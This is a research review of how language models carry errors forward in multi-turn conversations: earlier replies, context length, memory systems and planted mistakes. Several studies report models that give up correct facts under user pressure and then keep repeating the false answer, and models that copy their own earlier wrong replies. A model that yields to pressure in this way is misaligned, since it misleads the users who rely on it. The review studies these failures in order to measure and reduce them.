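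The answers seem to lower accuracy more than the text around them does. When the researchers cut each reply down to the bare answer, accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the original conversation in every model. In a smaller test with 150 questions and three models, they planted different kinds of text. Plausible but empty analysis did not clearly lower accuracy compared with "Noted." A false description of the video, followed by a promise to wait before answering, lowered accuracy only in InternVL3.5-8B. A plain wrong answer lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in each of the two open models and by about 6 in GPT-4.1, although with so few questions GPT-4.1's drop could be chance.

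In the filler version, the user sends six messages about getting their thoughts in order and then makes the full request. Three models, including GPT-4.1, scored within half a point of their one-paragraph result, and the other three lost between 1.6 and 5.3 points. Extra turns therefore lower scores little when the model has nothing to guess about. The researchers also pasted the whole conversation, including the replies, into a single message, which removed the turns but kept the claims made in them. Four of the six models scored about the same as in the real conversation, although InternVL3.5-14B gained 6.7 points.

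LLaVA-Video-7B's earlier replies explain only part of its lower accuracy. With those replies deleted, it still scored 24.8%, compared with 31.4% when it got all the clues in one paragraph. It apparently has trouble combining clues from separate messages even when it can't see its earlier answers.

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether models kept using the video. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events and, for comparison, the same number of other frames. With one paragraph, greying the relevant frames lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15.0 points more than greying the others. In conversation the difference was 5.7 points, and it rose to 13.7 when the models' own replies were removed. So models relied less on the video when their own replies were in view. Some of this may be harmless, because the replies were based on the original video, and a model that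 had already identified the right object could repeat its answer after the frames were greyed out.

These edits show that a model's earlier answers lower its accuracy, which the streaks alone could not show. The edits don't show whether an answer becomes harder to drop each time the model repeats it. To test that, researchers would have to plant the same wrong answer once in some copies of a conversation and four times in others.

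### The same edits in text conversations

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on Laban's text tasks. All five still did worse when the request came in pieces, by 13.7 points for Luna and up to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged.

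Leaving out the model's earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands but fell by 13.3 on Python functions, probably because a model can use an earlier draft of a program even when it needs changes. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average across the tasks. On the four tasks with clear right and wrong answers, the edit turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because repeating the same conversation can produce a different outcome. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) also found that leaving out the replies recovered part of the loss on Laban's math problems.

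The length of the replies wasn't the problem. In a smaller sample, Li and colleagues replaced each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same number of words. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when the word appeared only once.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse when given the request in pieces than when given it whole. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, though the researchers tried about six edits in each. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% hurt. The reply's distance from the final message made almost no difference. To separate the effect of the edits from luck, the researchers reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with and without them, and the edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average. The harm thus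 comes from particular replies, and many of the others are neutral or useful.

### How much is the user's fault?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the loss comes mainly from how the user communicates. A user who sends fragments leaves a lot unsaid, and the model fills the gaps with what a typical user would want. They consider this rational, since training rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones. Laban's simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption and just supplies the next fact, which the model may treat as a sign that its answer so far was fine. On this view, a larger or better-trained model would go wrong in the same way, because it would still lack information about what this particular user meant.

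To test a remedy, Liu and colleagues put another language model, the mediator, between the user and the model doing the task. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules that a model derived from earlier failures. The table shows average scores on four of Laban's tasks.

| Model | Whole request | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
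| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini far less. It scored 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a memory system that stores facts about the user. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't forgotten the facts but failed to work out what the user wanted done with them. They also note that strong and weak models lost a similar share of their scores in Laban's results, which is consistent with a problem that better models don't solve.

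This explains the first wrong guess well, but is less convincing about why the model keeps that guess. By the last message, the user has supplied every fact, and models do nearly as well with those facts in a list as with the original request, so the model could work out what the user meant.

The mediator experiment also removed both the user's vagueness and the model's earlier wrong answers, because the model doing the task received only the rewritten request, without the old transcript. Under one of the example rules, the mediator is even supposed to ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could come from either change. When Li and colleagues kept the user's wording fixed and changed only the replies, many outcomes still changed, which unclear wording can't explain.

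Laban and colleagues had already run a test that helps separate the two. At the end of a split conversation, the user restated every fact in one message, with the old transcript still in place. GPT-4o's average on the same four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, so a clear final request helps a lot. But the model scored 90.9 when it got the list of facts in a new conversation. The remaining 14.3-point gap can't be due to an unclear request, because the user had just restated every fact. For GPT-4o-mini, the remaining gap was 17.9 points.

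Suresh and colleagues tested 150 questions, choosing each new clue to contradict the model's current guess where possible. Accuracy was no better than with the fixed order of clues, which suggests that the user's failure to push back is not the main problem. GPT-4.1 scored 44.7%, ten points below its paragraph score, but reached 56.7% when they deleted its replies from these conversations.

Telling the model outright that it was wrong worked better, though not for every model. When the user did this after each of GPT-4.1's wrong answers, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.7%, close to the 54.7% it got from a paragraph. InternVL3.5-8B gained 11.3 points from a single correction before the last clue. On a set of 100 questions, LLaVA-Video-7B gained only one point from correction, while masking its replies added 22. The user in this experiment knew which answers were wrong, but real users often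 don't. A general instruction to ignore earlier answers doesn't require the user to know this, but it did not help Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 seven-clue conversations, where accuracy went from 58.0% to 54.7%.

There is also evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training can't close the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on split requests, even though the requests still arrived in pieces. After this training, the smallest model was less accurate on whole requests.

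## Context length and distance from the error, apart from what the context says

The edits to the video conversations show that a few short answers can do harm, but not what a large amount of text does. Even if the model says nothing false after its first mistake, a long chat gives it more to read than a short one and puts the mistake further back.

Suppose a user pastes in an article that gives 1937 as the year a bridge opened, but the model's summary gives 1932. Thirty thousand tokens later, the user asks how old the bridge was when the storm hit. To catch its mistake, the model has to find its own statement and the line in the article, notice that they disagree, and decide which to trust. For every token it writes, a model assigns weights to the earlier tokens according to how relevant they seem. In standard designs the weights add up to one, so any weight on the text in between leaves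 less for the two lines that matter. The model might also find both lines but reason badly about them, or not check at all.

### Padding that contains nothing false

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval separately from reasoning. They inserted thousands of tokens of unrelated essays into short problems, between the information and the question. In a separate run, they had the model copy out both parts word for word to check whether it could still find them. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as when the problems were short, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the tasks, much of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens.

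Blank space also hurt performance. In one example, the prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question asking for the value of x3. The model repeats the conditions correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but a few lines later it writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and stops without an answer.

The researchers then masked the filler, so that the model could use only the text it would have had in the short version. The only remaining difference was the distance between the information and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount, so competition from other text can't fully explain the drop. Distance can't fully explain it either, because accuracy also dropped when the information came right before the question in a long input.

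The results for commercial models are mixed. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on grade-school math and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on the math. Claude-3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, which is so far from the other figures that something else may have gone wrong. The paper also gives Claude-3.5 identical scores on two different tasks at every length, so at least one set is probably a mistake. These are older models, and the experiment measures only whether they answer correctly, since none of them had made an earlier statement to correct.

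### Shorter reasoning and fewer checks

Context length can also affect how much a model checks its work. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level math problems under several conditions. In one, the problem stood alone; in another, it followed a long passage of Shakespeare; and in a third, it was the user's second message, after an unrelated problem that the model had already answered. The table gives accuracy in percent and the change in average reasoning tokens compared with the problem alone.

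| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Accuracy after an unrelated problem | Reasoning after Shakespeare | Reasoning after an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | −43% | −40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | −32% | −19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | −51% | −18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | −14% | −6% |
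| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | −21% | +3% |

Every model reasoned less after the Shakespeare, and all but Kimi K2 reasoned less after an unrelated problem. Shorter reasoning didn't always lower scores much. On a set of science questions, Gemini wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens after an unrelated question, but its score fell only 0.9 points. On the same set, gpt-oss-120b's score fell 20.7 points after the Shakespeare. When the researchers reran 30 of the math problems 50 times each with two of the models, scores fell mostly on the medium and hard problems.

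On an easier set of math problems, a few hundred extra tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages shortened it by about half. The Shakespeare didn't seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the model at most wrote that the passage was irrelevant and continued.

The reasoning shrank mostly after the model had found an answer. With the Shakespeare text before the problem, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer in 12.4% fewer tokens, but the reasoning after that answer, where a model would normally double-check, shrank by 36.1%. Once it had stated a final answer in its reasoning, it stopped immediately 68% of the time, compared with 57% when it was given the problem alone.

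To test whether the context itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from finished pieces of reasoning and had the model write another 64 in their place, with different amounts of irrelevant text in front. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait" appeared in 11%, 10% and 5% of the continuations, respectively, and "maybe" in 23%, 17% and 9%. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the difference must come from the irrelevant text. The size of the effect is less certain, because all the pieces came from runs with extra context that had stopped at that point, which makes the model more likely to stop there again when the context is similar.

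Rodionov and colleagues also forced the model to make extra checks. How well these worked depended partly on whether redundant text was present. A longer context may therefore affect both how often a model checks and how much it gains from checking.

Kang and colleagues had found that most of what models write after a first answer only confirms it, which may be why cutting that text short does little harm on easy problems. The experiment measures how a model checks an answer it is still working on, not whether it withdraws something it told the user ten messages ago. But it suggests that as a conversation grows, a reasoning model will catch fewer mistakes before they reach the visible reply. Errors would then build up faster in the transcript, even if the model were just as likely to correct them afterwards.

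### Longer inputs in realistic tasks

Accuracy is also lower on longer inputs in tests built from realistic documents, but other things change along with length. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country. A reply counts as correct only if it meets every requirement, and each task has 16.6 requirements on average. The best of the ten models they tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

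Models solved fewer tasks as the input grew, with both low and high reasoning effort. Raising the effort lifted GPT-5.1's overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 did no better or did worse on several kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell most, by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The paper puts the longest group at over 120,000 tokens but elsewhere gives 65,000 as the maximum, so the exact lengths are unclear. Each length group contains different tasks, and a longer rulebook may simply have more rules to get wrong. The results therefore show only a correlation between length and accuracy, and they measure accuracy on new tasks rather than self-correction.

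Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, separated the effect of length from that of proof depth, the number of rules a model has to chain together. They gave models programs in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules, and asked whether a statement followed from each program. In the original test, deeper proofs came with longer programs, from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. Accuracy fell steeply with depth, and GPT-5.5, the best of eight models, scored 67% at depth 20, where guessing would give 50%. A statistical analysis attributed almost all of the decline to length, but length and depth rose together so closely that the analysis couldn't reliably separate their effects.

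The researchers then wrote 50 new programs of about 2,600 tokens each and asked questions of different depths about the same program. The table shows average accuracy for four open models.

| Proof depth | Tokens in original test | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy with about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
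| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 4, scores were about 20 points lower for the longer program. Among programs of the same length, scores were about 17 points lower at depth 10 than at depth 0. In the statistical analysis of this cleaner comparison, length and depth had comparable negative effects.

The extra tokens here are other rules and facts that look much like the relevant ones, so they distract more than Shakespeare or blank space would. In that respect they resemble a real conversation about one subject. Depth also has a counterpart in conversation, where a model may have to trace its latest answer back through several steps to find the false claim it rests on. The models often overlooked lines that were in the program. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements, claiming that conditions were unsupported when the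 program did contain them. A model that overlooks such a line could just as easily overlook the line that contradicts its own earlier claim, though the study didn't test this.

### Asking for a revision at different lengths

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction at different input lengths in *ContextGuard*. They had Qwen3.5-4B answer the CL-bench tasks, then tried two methods of improving its answers. In Self-Refine, a generic method, the model criticizes its draft once and then rewrites it freely. In ContextGuard, their own method, the model first lists which parts of the draft are confirmed and which may be missing or wrong, then edits only the doubtful parts. If the revision strays too far from the draft, the system goes back to the draft. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

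| Input tokens | Tasks | Without revision | Self-Refine | ContextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 | 671 | 67 (10.0%) | 74 (11.0%) | 106 (15.8%) |
| 4,000–8,000 | 559 | 51 (9.1%) | 59 (10.6%) | 70 (12.5%) |
| 8,000–16,000 | 339 | 43 (12.7%) | 45 (13.3%) | 52 (15.3%) |
| 16,000–32,000 | 197 | 15 (7.6%) | 17 (8.6%) | 24 (12.2%) |
| Over 32,000 | 133 | 7 (5.3%) | 4 (3.0%) | 11 (8.3%) |

Self-Refine helped a little on inputs under 32,000 tokens. On longer inputs, where Jin and colleagues write that it "collapses", it had a net loss of three tasks. If revision were equally likely to repair or break a task, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. ContextGuard's gain also shows no clear trend, at 5.8 points on the shortest inputs, 2.7 in the middle group and 3.0 on the longest. These results are consistent with long inputs making revision riskier, but they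 are far too little evidence to establish it.

These results show more clearly how much damage revision does overall. Self-Refine repaired 74 of the 1,716 tasks the model had first failed, but the number solved rose by only 16, so it must have broken 58 of the 183 the model had first solved. ContextGuard repaired 140 and broke 60. Without the lists of confirmed content, it repaired 108 and broke 88. Some of ContextGuard's advantage comes from reminding the model of its instructions before the first draft, not from correction. Without that reminder, its overall score fell from 13.85% to 12.22%.

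Length can also matter within a single answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared points in long answers where the text so far was equally accurate. Statements with more text before them were less often correct, but this effect appeared early and then levelled off. Length was not the main reason that errors cascaded. The paper estimated the effect of length statistically, without varying length directly.

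### Following one error after the model adopts it

Unlike these experiments, *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) follows a particular mistake as more of the conversation comes after it, using a procedure called Knowledge Answer Divergence. The researchers first ask a factual question in two different wordings and continue only if the model gets both right. The user then insists on a particular false answer in up to four messages. The first contradicts the model, the next two press the point, and the last appeals to a trusted reference. As soon as the model adopts the false answer, the researchers freeze the conversation and continue copies of it in different ways.

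Llama 3.2 3B could correctly answer that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, but under pressure it accepted Belgrade. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but didn't commit to it. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

These errors come from user pressure, so they differ from the errors a model makes without it. They are useful because the model has already shown it can answer correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure to recover.

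In the main comparison, every copy ended with the same request to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. Only the text before that request differed. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Text before the final request | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, including the false answer | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
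| The question and the model's first, right answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| The question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

With the full history, Llama repeated the false answer in 17 cases and was right in 16. With a neutral history, it was right in 42. It did worse with its own right answer in view than with nothing in view. The instruction to disregard earlier claims may have led it to disregard that answer too, but this difference could be due to chance after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

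The gap between Llama's full and neutral histories was the only difference in this comparison that held up after the adjustment. Qwen and DeepSeek usually recovered with the false answer still in view, which left little room for improvement. Six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, adopted 87 false answers between them in a separate test. They later gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. Most models tested thus showed no reliable benefit from losing the history. (Resets can also discard useful information, which matters if they are to serve as a remedy.)

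Length probably doesn't explain Llama's difficulty, because the whole exchange had to fit in an 8,192-token context. In another comparison, the researchers kept the history at about the same length but presented the false claim as an unverified quotation. Replies giving the false answer fell from 70 to 13 out of 167, and nearly all of the change came from Llama. This version also warned the model that the claim might be wrong, so the two histories differed in more than who made the claim. Still, histories of similar length led to very different numbers of false answers.

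An earlier run of the same 46 Llama cases shows which parts of the history mattered. With the full history, the model was right in 7 cases. When the researchers replaced the user's last push with neutral text but kept the model's false answer, it was right in 9. It was right in 20 when they deleted that last exchange, 23 when they deleted all the pressure, and 42 when they gave it no history. The full-history figure rose from 7 in this run to 16 in the later one, after the researchers changed some technical details of the setup, so small differences within either run mean little.

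How the same text is arranged across messages can also matter. In a test with equal numbers of messages and tokens, Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer in 51 of 110 cases when the user's four pushes came in separate messages, and in 21 when all four came in the last message. The other two models showed no reliable difference.

### Does an adopted error fade?

To test whether distance helps, Dutta and colleagues inserted five neutral exchanges between the false answer and the repeated question. In each, the user asked the model to reply with a single word such as "noted". In this experiment, the user had prompted the false answers with milder disagreement, such as "I may be mistaken, but could the answer be" followed by the false answer.

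Llama 3.2 3B adopted 47 false answers this way. When the researchers repeated the question immediately, the model answered correctly in 24 cases. When they repeated it after the five neutral exchanges, it answered correctly in 33, and the number of false answers fell from 14 to 7. When they reworded the question, correct answers rose from 29 without the exchanges to 37 with them. In a new conversation the model answered correctly in 39 cases, so the five neutral exchanges brought most of the improvement that a new conversation did.

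If extra turns and tokens were harmful in themselves, the one-word exchanges should have made recovery harder, though a few of them add very little text. The filler messages in the video test also did little harm to most models. The paper reports no significance test for the rise from 24 to 33, so some of it may be due to chance.

The result also didn't hold for errors the researchers had produced by wording the pressure differently. On 70 of those, Llama went from 1 right answer to 4 after the same delay when the question kept its wording, but from 11 to 27 when it was reworded. Qwen 3.5 4B went from 43 to 42 out of 60, and DeepSeek-R1 8B from 45 to 46 out of 50. Whether an error fades with distance may therefore depend on the model and on how the error arose. In Li and colleagues' text conversations, a reply's distance from the end hardly mattered.

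### When the system writes the error to memory

Some chat systems keep long-term notes about the user outside the transcript. The system updates these notes after each exchange, and the model reads them before later replies. If a reply contains a mistake, the notes may preserve it after the conversation has moved on.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the third exchange of simulated 15-exchange conversations and followed it through the remaining twelve. The errors concerned things such as the user's plans, preferences and routines. For example, the user might plan to travel on Tuesday while the planted reply gives the day as Thursday. This error can spread either when the system writes "Thursday" in its notes or when the user takes up the mistake and asks about trains on Thursday.

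To measure the routes separately, the researchers prepared a correct and a false version of the same reply. They then chose independently which version the memory system received and which version the simulated user responded to.

| | User responds to the correct reply | User responds to the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory receives the correct reply** | No error | Error enters through the question |
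| **Memory receives the false reply** | Error enters through memory | Error enters both ways |

The error's influence on ordinary replies faded quickly. When the error had entered both ways, Qwen2.5-7B repeated or relied on it in the next exchange 58.4 percentage points more often than in the conversation without an error. By the twelfth exchange, the difference was 4.0 points. For OLMo3-7B, the difference fell from 64.2 to 6.7 points.

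Part of this decline may occur because the user moves on to other subjects. To check, the researchers also asked directly about the affected fact at each point, without letting the question alter the conversation. In the first exchange after the error, the difference was larger on these direct questions, at 94.4 points for Qwen and 76.7 for OLMo. It also faded, but lasted longer than in ordinary replies. An error can therefore stop appearing in the conversation and return when the user asks about the affected fact.

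The memory route had the more lasting effect in both models. When an error entered only through the user's next question, its persistence depended more on whether later questions returned to the subject. Using both routes usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because one was often enough to produce the error. False preferences lasted longest in Qwen, and false plans lasted longest in OLMo.

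How the system stores its notes also affects how long an error lasts. The main experiment used a memory that the system rewrites after every exchange, and the error gradually disappeared from it. This is a form of forgetting, since a rewrite can drop a false note without anyone noticing that it was false. In a second design, the system stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones. Nothing overwrote the false entry, and the error remained in memory over long distances.

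The researchers then tried to remove the error from Qwen's conversations three exchanges after it entered. They restored the correct dialogue, the correct memory, or both, and measured how often Qwen still repeated the error when asked direct questions in the remaining exchanges.

| Repair | Excess errors, in percentage points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Dialogue only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
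| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Xiao and colleagues knew which statement was false and had a clean version of the conversation to restore, but a model in ordinary use has neither advantage. If it retracts "Thursday" in the chat but the system leaves the note unchanged, the user may have to correct the same mistake again.

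## How errors in the transcript breed more errors

A false statement in a transcript can make new mistakes more likely. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text, where mistakes cluster. For example, a student who got three sums wrong on a page of homework will probably get the fourth wrong too. To predict such pages well, a model has to assign a higher probability to errors that follow other errors. When the model writes the next line itself, that higher probability makes it more likely to produce an error.

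A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 90% of students get 2% of their sums wrong and the other 10% get 40% wrong. A student picked at random has a 5.8% chance of getting the first sum wrong. A student who does so is more likely to be in the error-prone 10%, so the chance of an error in the next sum rises to 28%. After two wrong sums it is 39%, although the sums are no harder. Chat models get further training that rewards right answers, which should weaken this tendency but may not remove it.

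A model may also copy a particular wrong answer. Both behaviors come from continuing a text in the same way as the earlier text, but they need different tests.

### A running total with planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task in which copying an old answer doesn't help. They gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each message the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time.

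A model that got 99% of additions right throughout would have an even chance of completing 69 without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models compared, had less than an even chance of completing 15. Its accuracy on single additions also fell as the conversation went on, so a small, constant error rate can't explain the result.

The scoring treats each addition separately, so a mistake isn't counted again when later totals carry it forward. If the correct total is 60 but the model's total is 57, and the next word is worth 10, then 67 counts as right.

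To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth exchange. Even when every earlier reply was right, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attributed to length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, although the number of exchanges stayed the same. They call this further loss self-conditioning.

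Larger models lost much less accuracy in this task as the conversation grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at the hundredth exchange when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history.

The scoring rule would mark a model wrong for correcting an earlier mistake and giving the true total. That probably doesn't explain the results, because these models replied without writing out any working, and in a separate test none of the large models could reliably add more than six numbers that way. They are unlikely to have recomputed a total from a hundred numbers.

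The task is artificial, so the researchers also looked at failures of AI agents on more realistic work. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) resembled self-conditioning. They based these figures on descriptions of what went wrong, which can't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

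### Giving the same wrong answer again

The video test did not settle whether repeating a wrong answer makes it harder to drop. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pigeonholing* with multiple-choice questions. In each transcript, the user asks a question, the model appears to give a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without comment. The researchers planted the same wrong answer once in some transcripts and several times in others. They use "pigeonholing" to mean the harm this context does compared with asking the question alone.

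Across six sets of questions, one planted mistake lowered the scores of three small open models by 10% to 42%, and five lowered them by 24% to 62%.

A transcript with five mistakes is also longer than a transcript with one, but length alone wouldn't push a model towards one particular wrong answer. Nam and colleagues tested whether planted mistakes do, using seven open models and hard science questions with four options each. If a model's wrong answers were spread randomly across the three wrong options, a third of them would match the planted one. After two planted mistakes, between 45% and 87% matched, depending on the model. After ten, between 75% and 99% did. The researchers had picked the planted option at random, so it was often one the model wouldn't have chosen. A model's accuracy on a question beforehand hardly predicted how well it would resist the planted mistake.

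This supports the idea that repetition entrenches an answer. But in most real conversations, the model doesn't give the same answer ten times without reasons.

Five planted mistakes also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on 43 spatial reasoning problems. A single wrong suggestion from the user lowered it more, by 45% and 39%. Each model had already failed its coding problems once, so the baseline there is a second attempt. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the models abandoned their usual view more often when the transcript showed them taking the opposite one (28% of replies) than when the user took it (18%).

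Models also copy earlier replies that contain no mistakes. One user asked whether people would buy a pill that promises a flat stomach in three days. Gemini's replies varied in wording when it saw only the question. When the transcript contained one of those replies five times, 44 of 50 new replies were identical to each other. Whether this copying does harm depends on what the model copies.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, looked for the same habit in conversations where the model had written the earlier replies. They used requests split into pieces, as Laban and colleagues had, and math problems in which the user first gives wrong figures and then corrects them. They define the strength of contextual inertia as the similarity between the model's final answer and its previous reply. GPT-4o scored this similarity from 1 to 5, where 1 means a completely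 fresh approach, 4 means the same steps with little more than the numbers changed, and 5 means nearly identical.

Most final answers closely resembled the reply before them. This is often what the user wants. Someone who supplies a missing price, for example, may need only the same calculation with a new number. But the similarity scores had much the same distribution whether the conversation ended with a right or a wrong answer. A model that checked its earlier replies for errors before reusing them should have copied less from the bad ones.

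In one conversation, the user wants to know the cost of physical therapy and gives the details one at a time. The user needs two sessions a week for six weeks, each lasting two hours, at $125 an hour, which comes to 24 hours and $3,000. But before the user gives the hourly price, the model suggests that insurance might cover 80% of the cost, though the user never mentioned insurance. Once it has the price, the model calculates $3,000, subtracts the invented insurance payment, and answers $600.

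Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify the cause of each failure, and it attributed between 70% and 90% of them to earlier replies. These were only GPT-4o's judgments, made after the answers were known to be wrong. When Li and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in similar tasks, only about half of the failed conversations succeeded. The models and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that GPT-4o's figure is too high.

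As in Laban and colleagues' tests, the models could usually still solve the problem. With one attempt at the final reply, their accuracy on split requests was more than 20 points lower than when they got the whole request at once. The gap was under 7 points when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

### What attention to earlier replies can show

If models imitate their own replies, it may show in their attention, the weights they give to earlier tokens as they write. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured the total attention a small model gave to the instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies during agent tasks such as navigating a maze. As the conversation grew, the share going to the model's replies rose steadily, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about level.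 Both kinds of message were accumulating, so the growing number of replies doesn't fully explain the difference.

Wan and colleagues also measured diagonal attention. When a model writes the tenth token of a reply, for example, its diagonal attention is the attention it gives to tokens within five places of the tenth in each earlier reply. A high value means the model is attending to its old replies in step with the new one, as a person might when copying a form line by line. They call this pattern and the imitation that goes with it conversational inertia.

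Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but not how it uses that information. A model could attend to an old reply to avoid repeating it. Agents also tend to write every reply in the same format, which would line up the tokens even if the model chose each action without copying earlier ones. Wan and colleagues averaged the weights from all the attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights) in the model's final layer, which could hide a few heads that do most of the copying. They say they haven't established that diagonal attention causes the poor performance.

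To establish a cause, researchers have to change what the model can read, as Suresh and colleagues did by masking earlier replies. Wan and colleagues did this in the maze by planting one of two sets of four earlier moves. One set led directly towards the current position, and the other went right, left, right, left. The model started from the same position every time and then had 60 moves of its own.

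After the back-and-forth start, a model that could see only its last six rounds scored 3.1. The planted moves dropped out of view within a few rounds, so the model couldn't have been copying them for the rest of the run. By then it had presumably made similar moves of its own, and it went on imitating those. When the history instead grew to twelve rounds before being cut back to the latest one, the score was 32.8, although the model saw about as many rounds on average. A bad pattern can evidently outlast the text that started it, as long as the model always has a few of its own recent replies to copy.

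### Suggestions the user has already rejected

After a model corrects a bridge's opening year from 1932 to 1937, both years stay in the transcript it processes before every later reply. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether suggestions from the user keep affecting answers after they are withdrawn.

In one of their 414 tasks, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the answer is $300. Partway through, the user suggests that the chef bought two bags, then writes "Ignore that revision," so the answer should still be $300. In another version, the user accepts the change, which makes the answer $150. In a third, the user asks two questions about the number of bags but proposes no change. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models, in percent.

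| What the user adds | All in one message | Spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Two clarifying questions | – | 51.0 |
| A change, then rejects it | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| A change, then accepts it | 85.1 | 49.9 |

A rejected suggestion lowered the score by 8.1 points in conversation, and the clarifying questions lowered it by 4.4, so the extra messages could account for roughly half of the loss. The rejected suggestion also lowered the score by 7.5 points when everything was in a single message. The model hadn't replied to the suggestion in that version, so the effect doesn't depend on the model first going along with it.

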